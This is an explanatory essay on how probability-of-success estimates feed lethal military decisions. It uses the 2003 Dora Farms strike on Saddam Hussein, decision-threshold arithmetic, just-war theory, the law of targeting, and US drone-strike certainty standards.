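# Using probability-of-success estimates in lethal military decisions

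## What the odds refer to and how they can be turned into a decision

A probability-of-success estimate is a stated chance that an attack or operation will achieve a defined result. Commanders often hear these estimates before they order an attack, such as the chance that a bomb will hit, that the man under surveillance is the man they want, or that a raiding party will get in and out. Some come from weapons trials and engineering models, others from the judgement of a single intelligence officer. Software now produces more of these estimates than it used to, and some weapons can act on one without a further human decision.

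To use an estimate, a commander has to know which event it refers to and how high it must be before attacking is better than holding back. Both were unclear when the United States tried to kill Saddam Hussein in the opening hours of the 2003 Iraq war. The attempt is a good first case because several participants have described that evening.

### The strike on Dora Farms

On 19 March 2003, CIA informants inside Iraq reported that Saddam Hussein's two sons were at Dora Farms, a compound on the Tigris southeast of Baghdad, and that Saddam would return there that night. President George W. Bush and his advisers spent the afternoon deciding whether to bomb it, two days before the air campaign was due to begin. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, recalls in his memoir that he asked his air commander, Lieutenant General Michael "Buzz" Moseley, for the odds. The arms-control scholar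 Lewis (2007) quotes the exchange in *Tommy Franks, Ladies and Gentlemen*. Moseley put the probability of mission success with a single aircraft at .5. When Franks asked what it would take to get to one hundred percent and suggested two planes, Moseley replied that the probability then went to 1.0.

It is wrong to add the two aircraft's chances of getting through. If each has a 0.5 chance and their outcomes are independent, both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so at least one gets through with probability 0.75. A third aircraft would have raised this to 0.875, Lewis's "nearly ninety percent", but no number of aircraft would have raised it to 1. Even 0.75 is too high if a single cause, such as an alert air defence, could have stopped both.

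The journalist Bob Woodward's reconstruction of the same evening for the Washington Post (2004) gives the 50% a narrower meaning. In his account, Franks asked how likely it was that one F-117, a stealth aircraft, would get through and drop its two bombs, and the Air Force could offer only a 50% chance. Franks then ordered a second aircraft, figuring that it would improve the odds, which is a looser but sounder claim than the memoir's 1.0.

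In both versions the number described aircraft and bombs. Other people separately estimated the chance that Saddam would be at the target. The head of the CIA's Iraq operations group, whom Woodward calls Saul, told Bush it was "about 75 percent certain" that Saddam was there or about to return. Saul is probably Luis Rueda, who ran the agency's operations inside Iraq. Years later, in CBS News' *Ex-CIA officer on the strike that could have averted Iraq War*, Rueda recalled telling the president "60 to 70 percent".

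Both F-117s reached Baghdad and dropped four 2,000-pound bombs, and cruise missiles followed, but Saddam survived. By Rueda's account, Saddam told his FBI interrogators after his capture that he had been at the farm but had left long before the strike. Woodward, writing a year later, still considered it an open question whether Saddam had been there that night. Franks had asked Moseley whether the aircraft would get through, and both did, which was better than the 0.5 odds, but those odds did not cover whether the strike would kill Saddam.

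### Success as a chain of events

For an attack on a person to succeed, the target must be present, the attackers must have identified him correctly, the weapon must hit, the hit must have the intended effect, and that effect must serve the wider aim. Each of these has its own probability, and each probability is conditional: it is the chance that one event happens given that the earlier ones have happened. Probability theorists write this with a vertical bar, so that P(hit | present) means the chance of a hit given that the target is present. The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of its links:

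P(success) = P(present) × P(identified | present) × P(hit | present, identified) × P(effect | all the above) × P(aim served | all the above)

The probability that a whole chain of events succeeds falls with each added link, because the links' probabilities are multiplied. Five links at 0.9 each give 0.59. At Dora Farms, Saul's 75% for Saddam's presence and the corrected 75% for at least one aircraft give 0.56. That product leaves out the chance that the bombs would kill a man inside the compound. If that chance was 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the product falls to 0.45, and to 0.36 with the lower end of Rueda's range. On these figures, anyone who took Moseley's 1.0 for the odds of killing Saddam would have overestimated them by a factor of more than two.

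The links also need exact wording, especially about time. Rueda told CBS News that he expected Saddam at the farm between 1 a.m. and 3 a.m. and thought he would probably be gone before sunrise. *The Baghdad Strikes* (2003), the Air & Space Forces Association's account of the mission from the Air Force side, has the F-117s releasing their bombs at 5:30 a.m., thirteen minutes after dawn, while CBS News puts the impact at 4:42. On either timing, the strike depended on Saddam being there when the bombs landed, which was less likely than his being there at some point in the night.

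The identification was also uncertain. Satellite photographs showed 36 security vehicles under the palm trees, which CIA officers took as protection for more than one or two people. Bush asked whether the farm might be where Saddam had put all the children. The same problem arose in a later attempt on 7 April, when a B-1 bomber destroyed a Baghdad restaurant after a source reported that Saddam had walked in. The Air & Space Forces Association remarks that the man might have been one of his doubles. In such cases, people can easily confuse the chance that an informant reports Saddam when he is there with the chance that he is there when an informant reports him. The first may be very high and the second much lower, because the second also depends on the base rate, meaning how often Saddam is in such a place to begin with.

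Reporters saw the results of the strike ten weeks later, when they visited the farm with Tim Madere, the Army colonel whose job was to search it. According to CBS News' *At Saddam's Bombed Palace*, one weapon had missed the compound and others had landed just outside its wall. The main palace was wrecked but still standing, and Madere thought a person inside could have survived. The Air Force general who commanded the strike had said that if Saddam was there, he was probably killed. That is a conditional probability, so it could have been true even though Saddam was miles away.

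Madere also found no bunker, although the belief that there was one had shaped the whole plan. The first proposal that Bush heard was for 15 to 17 Tomahawk cruise missiles, which put no pilot at risk. Then an informant reported a *manzul* at the farm, a word that Woodward says can mean "place of refuge" or "bunker". The CIA team leader in northern Iraq chose "bunker". Cruise missiles could not penetrate a bunker, so the planners turned to the F-117, which carried heavier bombs but had a 50% chance of getting through. When the team leader searched the site himself on 24 March, he found a pantry instead. The doubtful translation had put two pilots in danger and added a step at which the strike could easily fail.

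### A shot, a mission and a war

People most easily confuse one kind of odds with another at the last link, from Saddam's death to the wider aim. The odds for a shot are the chance that a particular aircraft will deliver its bombs. The odds for a mission are the chance that it will achieve its object, here the killing of one man. The odds for a war are the chance of a political result, and they may hardly change when a shot or a mission succeeds. Bush's advisers hoped that Saddam's death might break the regime and make the invasion unnecessary, which Woodward describes as unlikely but possible. So even if the strike had been certain to kill Saddam, it would probably not have achieved its most ambitious aim.

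Nobody at that morning's meeting put a number on the chance of winning the war itself. Bush asked Moseley whether he could win, and Moseley, careful not to promise victory, answered that he had everything he needed to win. Events then showed how widely outcomes can differ between levels. The mission failed, yet American forces were inside Baghdad within three weeks. The war lasted years longer than its planners expected, and *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Stout, 2014) judges it at most a qualified success.

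The outcome that a probability refers to must also be defined beforehand. Two days after the strike, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld called it successful. One of the F-117 pilots told the Air & Space Forces Association that it had knocked the regime off balance, and an officer at the air operations centre said that, whether or not the bombs got Saddam, he was never a significant factor afterwards. These may be fair claims about the war, but they have no bearing on the odds that Bush heard, which were the odds that Saddam would be at the farm. Stout thought the only real result was a day of confusion over whether Saddam was alive.

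### The decision threshold

Once a commander has a probability for the right event, the question is whether it is high enough. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman states the underlying logic in a book on uncertainty in foreign policy. As Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, puts it, nobody can logically support a decision without believing that its chances of success are large enough for the expected benefits to exceed the expected costs. The standard rule of decision theory turns this into a formula. Let p be the probability of success, B the value of success, L the loss from failure, and C the harm that the attack causes whether it succeeds or fails. Holding back counts as zero. Then:

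expected value of attacking = pB − (1 − p)L − C

This is greater than zero when p(B + L) is greater than L + C. Dividing through gives the decision threshold, the lowest probability of success at which acting is better than not acting:

act if p > (L + C) / (B + L)

Suppose that B is 10, L is 5 and C is 1. The threshold is 6/15, or 0.40. If the loss from failure, L, is 20 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 21/30, or 0.70. An attack with a 55% chance of success meets the first threshold but not the second. All values here and below are illustrative, and whether lives can enter such a formula at all is a matter for moral argument.

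| Value of success (B) | Loss from failure (L) | Harm either way (C) | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 1.00 |

In the bottom row, the harm the attack causes whether or not it succeeds equals the value of success. The threshold is then 1, and even certain success brings no net gain. If the harm is any greater, better weapons and intelligence cannot make the attack worthwhile unless they also reduce that harm.

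Most of the Oval Office argument that Woodward reports was about the terms of this formula, though nobody there wrote it down. The value of success was a shorter war and many lives saved. The loss from failure included the risk to two pilots flying in before anyone had suppressed the air defences, a war that began before the defence of Israel was ready, and the danger that Iraq would use the strike as a pretext to burn its oil wells or fire Scud missiles. The harm either way was to the women and children at the farm, a concern Bush kept raising.

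Several advisers made arguments that lowered the threshold without changing the odds. Vice President Dick Cheney argued that even a miss would rattle Saddam and might disrupt his chain of command, which amounts to a smaller L. Rumsfeld and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Richard Myers, said that Iraqi propaganda would claim dead women and children whatever the bombs hit. If they were right, killing civilians would do less additional political damage, but the deaths themselves would still count in the calculation.

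The planners also accepted a lower chance of success to reduce the risk to civilians. According to CBS News, they left the main residence off the target list for fear of killing women and children, which left standing a building where Saddam could have survived. With B at 10 and L at 5, a change of plan that cuts C from 4 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40. By this rule, the change is worth making if it reduces the chance of success by less than 20 percentage points.

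Many soldiers and scholars doubt that the p in the formula means anything. James Mattis, a Marine general who later became defense secretary, wrote that it is "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome" of a military action. Friedman replies that if this were strictly true, no option could have a better chance than any other, and nobody could call any decision to use force a mistake. He finds a weaker objection more plausible, that such estimates have some value but only at a broad level of generality. He also grants that expected-value calculations cannot supply the beliefs they rely on. The p for a single raid is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes it will succeed, and careful people can disagree about it. The formula adds consistency, because an officer who recommends an attack is committed to the view that p exceeds the threshold, and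 colleagues can ask for both numbers.

An estimate can be compared with a threshold only if it is a number. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs told President John F. Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Friedman reports that the officer who wrote the phrase meant it as a warning and later put the odds at about three in ten. The commandant of the Marine Corps read it to mean that the plan should have worked, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed it. A reader could take "a fair chance" to meet any threshold in the table above, although three in ten is below all of them.

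American defence planners now attach percentages to their terms for likelihood, but the ranges are wide. *Rethinking Risk in Great Power Competition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an assessor judges by intuition how likely a hazard is and then converts the judgement into one of four levels. The lowest level covers roughly 0 to 20% and the highest 81 to 100%, which leaves two levels for the sixty points in between. Thresholds such as 0.40 and 0.70 fall in that middle range, so the level alone may not show whether an estimate is above or below the threshold. The brief also criticises the method for not tying risks to positive outcomes. In the terms used here, planners record p and L but not B, which is needed to compute a threshold.

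### Whether the number deserves trust

The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of p. An analyst is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability prove true, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of many estimates taken together, so Saddam's absence from Dora Farms does not show that 75% was the wrong figure. About one in four claims given that probability should turn out to be false. Calibration is also not enough on its own. If 30% of the raids in a campaign succeed, an analyst who gives every raid a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but those estimates don't help anyone choose between raids.

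A long run of results is more informative. Human Rights Watch (2003) found that 50 strikes on top Iraqi leaders during the invasion killed dozens of civilians and none of the intended targets. If each strike had an independent 10% chance of killing its target, all 50 would fail in about one in two hundred such campaigns. The strikes were surely not independent, since they relied on the same methods for locating people, so the run is less surprising than that. Still, any staff that had routinely given such strikes a 50% chance of success would have been badly miscalibrated, and the civilian deaths show that the strikes caused harm C without ever achieving B.

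Analytic confidence, as distinct from probability, describes how sound the basis of an estimate is and how far new information could move it. An analyst can be completely confident in a 50% estimate for a coin toss, yet give the same estimate for an election because she has not looked into it. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of opinion that reasonable analysts could hold, and responsiveness to new information, or how much the estimate is likely to change with further work in the time available. They argue that these three can vary independently of one another and of the probability.

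The estimate of Saddam's whereabouts was weak by all of these measures. The CIA had only one source, a man who ran security at the farm, for the claim that Saddam was there or about to return. The team leader in Iraq relayed the report that Saddam "must" be coming back, knowing that in context "must" meant maybe. Recollections of the odds the CIA gave Bush range from 60 to 75%. New reports kept arriving through the afternoon, and one changed the choice of weapon.

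A poorly supported 0.6 and a well-supported 0.6 give the same result in a strict expected-value calculation. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that most decision theorists therefore think confidence in an estimate shouldn't matter, but they give two reasons why it should. The first is that many people think it wrong to cause harm without concrete evidence, however probable the justification may look. The second concerns timing, which the expected-value formula can accommodate.

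### The value of waiting

The rule so far compares attacking now with never attacking, but commanders can usually also wait and learn more. With the values from the top row of the table (B = 10, L = 5, C = 1) and p = 0.6, attacking now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 3. If the commander could instead wait until he knew for certain whether the attack would succeed, there is a 0.6 probability that he would learn it would, attack, and gain 10 − 1 = 9. Otherwise he would call it off and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, provided that the target is still there when he is ready to attack.

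If s is the chance that the target stays, waiting is worth 5.4 × s. Attacking now is worth 3, so waiting is better whenever s is above 0.56. The commander should therefore wait unless the chance of losing the target exceeds about 44%, even though the odds of 0.6 are well above the threshold of 0.40. If failure is valued at −20, attacking now at 0.6 is worth −3, and waiting is better however likely the target is to be lost.

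Waiting is most valuable if it reveals for certain whether the strike would succeed, but it can settle only some links in the chain. More surveillance may establish whether a man is in a building, but not whether a bomb will work. Suppose the 0.6 combines a 0.75 chance that the target is present with a 0.8 chance that the strike kills him if he is. A commander who waits until he is sure the target is present then attacks at odds of 0.8, which is worth 6, and he gets to do so three times in four. Waiting is now worth 4.5 × s, and the highest risk of losing the target that he should accept falls from 44% to 33%.

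Information has no value to a decision it could not change. If another day of watching would move the estimate from 0.6 to either 0.75 or 0.45, both figures are still above 0.40, so the commander attacks in either case and the delay only gives the target time to leave. This is why the timing of an attack depends more on how much new information could change the estimate than on the general quality of the evidence. In 2007 analysts were virtually certain that a site in Syria called al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme, but they had found none of the programme's other parts, and the CIA director could offer Bush the judgement only with low confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material and that there were still good ways to learn more about it. The chance of losing the target was close to nil. Bush declined to strike, and Israel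 destroyed the reactor later that year. By contrast, by spring 2011 further watching of Osama bin Laden's compound at Abbottabad was unlikely to reveal much, and each week added to the risk that he would leave.

At Dora Farms the target could move within hours. Officials quoted in *CIA Had Fix on Saddam* (2003) spoke of "a target of opportunity" that might not reappear, but they also believed with "a high probability" that Saddam would stay for hours to come. The second belief is an estimate of s, and it seems to have been too high. Bush had given Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq and held the strike until the ultimatum expired. "Waiting for the deadline basically meant that we were not going to get Saddam," Rueda told CBS News. If he is right, the Americans lost their target by waiting. Bush waited to honour the ultimatum, and the sum above does not include the value of a president keeping his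 word.

Deliberating about a strike also means waiting. The bombs of the 7 April strike landed 47 minutes after the tip about the restaurant. Officials told the Air & Space Forces Association that most of that time was spent discussing whether to attack, and that the bomber crew needed 12 minutes after the decision.

### Where machines enter

Minutes of this kind are one reason armed forces want software in the process. The software comes in two forms, which differ in who applies the threshold. A decision-support system gives a human information, rankings or recommendations but does not order the attack. It might pick out vehicles in drone video, estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill, or list buildings in order of likely military use. In principle, the system supplies part of p, and the commander supplies B, L and C and makes the comparison. But if the program displays only candidates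 that score above some cut-off, whoever chose the cut-off has already applied a threshold to the candidates the commander never sees.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. People must set its threshold in advance, in the software or in the order to activate, for encounters whose stakes they can only estimate. A threshold of 0.40 that suits an empty road is too low for a crowded one, because the harm C is greater there.

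The Tomahawks fired at Dora Farms show what it means for the decision to come early, although they were not autonomous in this sense because people had chosen the coordinates. More than an hour after the launch, the White House heard that a convoy had pulled into the compound, and Bush asked whether it was full of kids. His national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said that the man on the ground thought it looked like the kind of convoy that would bring Saddam. According to Woodward, the missiles had no self-destruct mechanism and would have struck whatever she answered.

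## Moral and legal arguments about acting on odds

Moral philosophers and lawyers consider who bears the harm of an attack, which the decision threshold leaves out. In the just-war tradition, a centuries-old body of thought about when war is permissible and how to fight it, a government may not start a war that is unlikely to achieve its aim, even if the aim is good. The law of war requires an attacker to be reasonably sure that a target is legitimate, however likely the attack is to succeed.

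### Reasonable prospect of success

Just-war theorists set several conditions for starting a war, including a just cause, the failure of peaceful means, and a reasonable prospect of success. Eckert explains the last condition in *Private Military Companies and the Reasonable Chance of Success*. War destroys lives and property whatever its cause, and if the cause fails, nothing good offsets the destruction. Some theorists, such as Alex Bellamy, treat the condition as a matter of prudence. Eckert thinks it is a moral one, because the losses also fall on others. She writes that a hopeless war is suicidal for the state that starts it and "homicidal and unjust" towards the state it attacks.

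Theorists disagree about what success means. Many mean what Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, called the overthrow of the enemy. Michael Walzer objects that fighting should stop as soon as the just goals are within political reach, and James Turner Johnson instead judges success by the return of order after the war. Eckert replies that these broader aims still depend on some military success, because if a state could get what it wanted without defeating anyone, war would not be its last resort.

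Her main example shows how unstable the odds can be. By early 1995 a rebel movement in Sierra Leone had advanced to within twenty kilometres of the capital, and the government's army was close to defeat. In April the government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African military company. With a small number of the company's men fighting beside it, the army retook the areas that held the country's mineral wealth, and in November 1996 the rebels signed a peace accord. The accord required the company to leave, and by the following May the government had fallen. An adviser estimating the government's chances in early 1995 would have had to guess that it could hire better soldiers. Whether the government succeeded also depends on whether the outcome is judged at the end of 1996 or six months later.

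The probability-of-success principle seems to condemn people who resist with almost no chance of winning. The Jewish fighters of the Warsaw ghetto could not have defeated the German army in 1943, but few people think they were wrong to fight. The American Catholic bishops addressed such cases in a 1983 letter on war and peace, quoted by the military ethicist Renic (2026) in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*. They wanted the principle to prevent "hopeless resistance" where the result would clearly be disproportionate or futile, but they accepted that defending key values "against even great odds" may sometimes be right.

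Counting more outcomes as success is one way to reconcile these statements. Resisters who don't win a battle may still give others time to escape or make the next aggressor hesitate. But if resistance itself counts as success, all resistance succeeds, and the principle can no longer rule any of it out.

The threshold formula gives a better answer. People whom the enemy will kill in any case lose little more by fighting and failing, so L, the loss from failure, is small. If B is 10, L is 0.5 and C is zero, the threshold is below 0.05. The same formula sets a high threshold for a government that fights a hopeless war when surrender would leave most of its citizens alive, because L is then very large. Most of the people who would suffer that loss also had no say in the decision to fight.

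### Renic's case against calculating the odds of war

Renic asks whether AI decision-support systems could improve such judgements, and he expects calculation to make decisions worse. He concedes that reasonable prospect of success is among the just-war principles that seem most open to calculation, along with a newer principle that limited strikes should not risk escalating into open war.

Renic first objects that wars have no common scale for success. For Ukraine, success might mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the territory Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Other wars have had other aims, and aims can change during a war. Software that learns from past cases needs cases with comparable outcomes, and Renic doubts that wars provide them. This objection is strong against a model trained on a list of wars marked "won" and "lost", but weaker against an estimate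 for one stated outcome, such as Ukraine still being independent in three years. Choosing that outcome is still a political and moral decision that somebody must make.

Renic then turns to will, esprit de corps and luck, which analysts cannot measure. They can count equipment, money and natural resources, as the Global Firepower ranking does for 145 militaries, but estimates based only on these will favour the better-equipped side. American officials in Vietnam relied on enemy body counts and other statistics, many of them irrelevant or wrong, and underestimated how long the North Vietnamese and the Vietcong would keep fighting.

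Renic worries most that people will calculate the odds of victory instead of asking what a just peace requires. Nobody doubted that NATO would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya in 2011, and Renic supposes that a capable AI system would have predicted the same. The country then disintegrated politically, and slave markets appeared on its coast. The forecast would have been right about the military victory but would not have shown whether a just peace would follow. Renic argues that success must be measured against a just peace, which includes at least decent treatment of the defeated, and that calculation cannot settle what sacrifices such a peace is worth.

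Renic admits that unaided human judgement also has a very poor record. People who fight wars have always tended to overestimate their chances and underestimate their losses. Revenge, fear and frustration have led to wars that no sober calculation would have supported. In February 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine to fall quickly. Renic grants that software free of anger and groupthink might help leaders reject wars they cannot win. But he argues that such systems inherit the biases of their data and sometimes invent facts, and that their errors may be as bad as human ones but harder to find and correct.

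That reply defends only part of Renic's argument. The experts who misjudged Ukraine could weigh morale and will and were still wrong, so these factors are hard for people to judge as well as for software. Officials also neglected the question of peace in Vietnam and Libya without AI. But a poor human record does not show that a machine would do better; only the machine's own forecasting record could show that. Renic can still claim that leaders who receive a precise figure for military victory will think less about what comes after it. He supports this claim with historical examples, which cannot separate the effect of the figures from the habits of the people who used them.

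Much of the argument also does not apply to an officer who writes down "60%" and gives her reasons. The case for explicit numbers rests on how poorly words convey probability. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, notes that American intelligence analysts may call an event "likely" at 55% and "unlikely" at 45%. A commander could easily think the two are far apart. Voss, an Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, also writes that analysts tend to either fully accept or fully reject evidence of uncertain accuracy, and so become overconfident. A number keeps the doubt visible, and colleagues can later compare it with what happened. Leaders can address part of Renic's concern by writing down what peace the war is meant to bring before they ask for the odds.

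Renic wants to build extra time into the decision process so that people can weigh political and moral considerations. He also wants tests to find the points at which users can no longer override a system. He thinks the danger extends to limited strikes, where people working with software may favour action over inaction without good reason, much as goalkeepers tend to dive at a penalty instead of standing still.

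### Killing someone who may be a civilian

For a single strike the moral question is often how sure the attacker must be that a particular person is a fighter. Suppose a drone crew is watching a man on a road. Let q be the probability that he is a fighter, G the good that killing him would do if he is, and M the moral cost of killing him if he is a civilian. Someone who treats the decision like any other bet will apply the threshold formula, with G as the value of success, M as the loss from failure and no other harm:

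attack if q > M / (G + M)

If M is 9, the crew must be at least 90% sure when G is 1, 50% sure when G is 9, and 10% sure when G is 81. In the last case, the rule permits them to kill a man who is nine times as likely to be a civilian as a fighter, because the gain, G, is so large.

Many people find that result unacceptable, and a rights-based view explains why. A civilian has a right not to be attacked, and he keeps it even if the attackers think he might be a high-value target. On this view, nobody may shoot unless the probability that the person is a legitimate target reaches some minimum, say 0.95, whatever the expected benefit.

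Any minimum probability below 1 accepts some false positives. A thousand strikes on individuals, each with exactly a 0.95 probability of being a combatant, would kill about fifty civilians. A minimum of 1 would rule out practically every attack, and with it nearly all war. Defenders of a minimum can answer that demanding strong evidence in court is not pointless, even though courts still convict some innocent people.

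Emergencies are a harder case for the rights-based view. Suppose a driver speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores every warning, and the soldiers think there is a 50% chance that he is carrying a bomb that would kill twenty people. Few people would insist that the soldiers be 95% certain before firing. Someone who accepts the betting rule will say that saving twenty lives at a checkpoint is the same benefit as saving twenty by killing an important commander, so if one can lower the required certainty, the other can too. A defender of the rights-based view can reply that the driver's own conduct caused the alarm and that the soldiers have no way to learn more before he arrives. A rule could lower the required certainty because the threat is urgent, but not because the target is important. Killing a senior commander asleep in a farmhouse, whom a drone can watch all night, would then require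 as much certainty as killing a junior one.

The kind of evidence may matter as well as the amount. Suppose that 19 of the 20 men in a camp are fighters and the twentieth is visiting his brother. If the attackers consider only the make-up of the camp, each man has a 95% chance of being a fighter, and nothing the visitor does can lower that figure. This may partly explain the demand for concrete evidence that Friedman and Zeckhauser described. Renic, citing the philosopher Seth Lazar, warns that such abstract cases can sanitise war by leaving out its misery and terror.

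### What the law requires of an attacker

The main legal text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but the basic duty to distinguish civilians from combatants is customary law and binds every state. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 51 contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57 requires precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

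The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, reads Article 50 as allowing attacks despite some doubt. If any doubt barred an attack, the article would forbid almost all of them. Under ICRC guidance, which Voss quotes, the standard cannot be as strict as in a criminal trial and "must reflect the level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances". Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, planners who have even slight doubt must call for more information and, if need be, order further reconnaissance. On this reading, an attacker who still lacks reasonable certainty after doing what is feasible may not attack.

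*"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*, a legal article in Just Security, describes the certainty required to attack as a sliding scale. It quotes Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, who argues that at a high headquarters with ample surveillance and time, what is reasonable "may very well approach certainty". A soldier who must decide quickly and with little information may act on much less. The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose essay the article cites, derives the stricter end of the scale from the presumption of civilian status and the duty to take feasible precautions. A commander who could easily have learned more but did not try has failed in that duty. Another scholar, Geoffrey Corn, proposes specific standards of proof for different situations, with a very high one for attacks on irregular fighters away from active combat.

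The ICRC also lists factors that should determine how certain an attacker must be: the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include the value of the target. It is closer to a minimum level of certainty that varies with urgency than to the betting rule, under which a valuable enough target can justify an attack despite almost any doubt.

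Investigators judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes this person as a trained and competent commander in similar conditions, who must assess the facts in good faith. A bad outcome alone does not prove a breach. In March 2019, an air strike at Baghuz in Syria killed between four and sixty-four civilians, depending on the source. Allied Syrian forces had given assurances that no civilians were in the area. American troops on the ground had not identified any, and nobody had spotted any in drone video. Voss reports that a general who reviewed the strike concluded that the ground commander had relied on inaccurate data "through no fault of his own".

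The standard protects officers from being judged in hindsight, but alone it could reward them for knowing little. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war-crimes tribunal dealt with this by requiring commanders to set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on potential targets.

### Why good odds do not make an attack lawful

A probability-of-success estimate bears on proportionality, because an attack that will probably fail offers less military advantage to weigh against the harm to civilians. The estimate does not settle who the target is or how much civilian harm is excessive. A 99% chance of killing a man does not justify the attack if he is a civilian. If he is a commander at home with eight relatives, a larger bomb might raise the chance of killing him from 60% to 95%, but it might also make the attack more likely to be unlawful by putting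 all eight relatives in greater danger.

The law can also permit an attack that will probably fail to achieve its stated purpose. Just Security's contributors give the example of a group made up entirely of enemy fighters, which attackers may lawfully strike even if the one man they want is probably elsewhere. Waiting until he is likely to be present is a policy choice.

The United States began striking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific in September 2025. The strikes have raised a dispute about the legal status of the people targeted, which more accurate weapons could not resolve. The Trump administration says it is targeting drug traffickers from cartels it considers terrorist groups. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), some legal experts call the strikes illegal killings, because American forces may not deliberately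 target civilians merely for suspected crimes.

A decision-support system can make it harder to separate the probability that a target has been correctly identified from the question of whether anyone may attack it. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* gives the example of a program that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank posing a threat and recommends long-range artillery. Even if the 85% is accurate, whether anyone may fire also depends on who is nearby and what destroying the vehicle would achieve. In the ICRC's view, technical indicators can never replace the legal judgements that people must make, and those people and their commanders remain responsible for them. Commanders must assess information from all available sources, so the ICRC accepts that software can help but thinks an attacker who relies on one system's output alone is unlikely to have met that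 obligation. It is especially wary of programs that merge several steps of analysis into a single recommendation, because the user may be left to decide only whether to trust the machine.

Dorsey makes a related argument about the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" that the United States and some of its allies have used. A strike projected to kill fewer civilians than this number may go ahead without approval from a higher level. Dorsey argues that proportionality is a judgement about one attack in its circumstances, and that a fixed number encourages officers to treat it as arithmetic. AI systems that estimate casualties could strengthen this habit. A commander who sees a figure early may anchor on it even when new information suggests it is wrong, and one who keeps accepting such figures may lose the skill to judge without them.

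A cut-off based on expected civilian deaths doesn't account for what a strike would achieve. Suppose strikes above a cut-off of ten need approval from a higher level. A local commander could then approve a strike that would kill a courier and nine civilians, but not one that would kill eleven civilians and prevent a massacre, even though the strike on the courier is much more likely to be disproportionate. Using an average can also obscure the risk of many deaths, because a one-in-ten chance of killing fifty people counts as five expected deaths, which is below the cut-off.

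These cases are a weaker objection to a cut-off used only to decide which strikes need senior approval. Senior officers cannot review every strike, and the number of lives at risk is a sensible reason to involve them. It is a mistake, however, to treat a figure below the cut-off as proof that a strike is proportionate. Commanders still need casualty estimates, because they cannot judge whether harm would be excessive without some idea of how much to expect. Dorsey herself accepts that AI tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

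### "Near certainty" and "reasonable certainty" in American policy

American presidents have added their own standards for strikes on terrorism suspects outside active war zones. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that President Barack Obama's May 2013 guidance required near certainty of the target's identity. The guidance also required near certainty that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. A White House spokesman quoted by PBS said these protections went beyond legal requirements. The lawyers in Just Security think that is partly a misunderstanding. They argue that the law itself may require something close to near certainty when officials have weeks of surveillance and face no urgent threat.

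| Rules | Certainty about the target | Certainty that no civilian will be hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Trump, 2017 | Reportedly reasonable certainty that the target is present | Near certainty, with exceptions |
| Biden, 2022 | Near certainty that the person belongs to an approved group | Near certainty |
| Trump, since January 2025 | 2017 rules restored | 2017 rules restored |

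President Donald Trump's first administration kept the standard of near certainty that civilians would not be harmed in the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), but let agencies propose variations. Officials under President Joe Biden later reviewed how those variations had worked. Common Dreams (2021), relaying the New York Times, reported that the rules for certain countries often kept near certainty for women and children but accepted reasonable certainty for adult men. Under such rules, a civilian man had less protection because of his age and sex.

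In October 2022, Biden signed stricter rules, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (2023), which officials later partly declassified. According to Kokotakis (2023), drone operators outside conventional war zones again needed the president's permission to strike suspected militants. Like Obama's White House guidance, the rules included a procedure for exceptions. According to a Just Security assessment, a president can override such policies, possibly without the public knowing.

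The published rules do not define "near certainty" as a specific probability. If it meant a 95% chance that a strike would hurt no civilians, and strikes were independent, a series of twenty would have a 64% chance of hurting at least one civilian. At 99%, that chance would be 18%. Without a number, nobody can check whether officials who claim near certainty are well calibrated.

On 30 January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and restored his own 2017 rules. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), sent to Congress in February, confirms that these rules have governed "direct action" since then. On paper, the default therefore still requires near certainty that no non-combatant will be hurt. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former national security officials described a looser practice.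 They said the administration had allowed officers at lower levels to authorise lethal force and had widened the categories of target.

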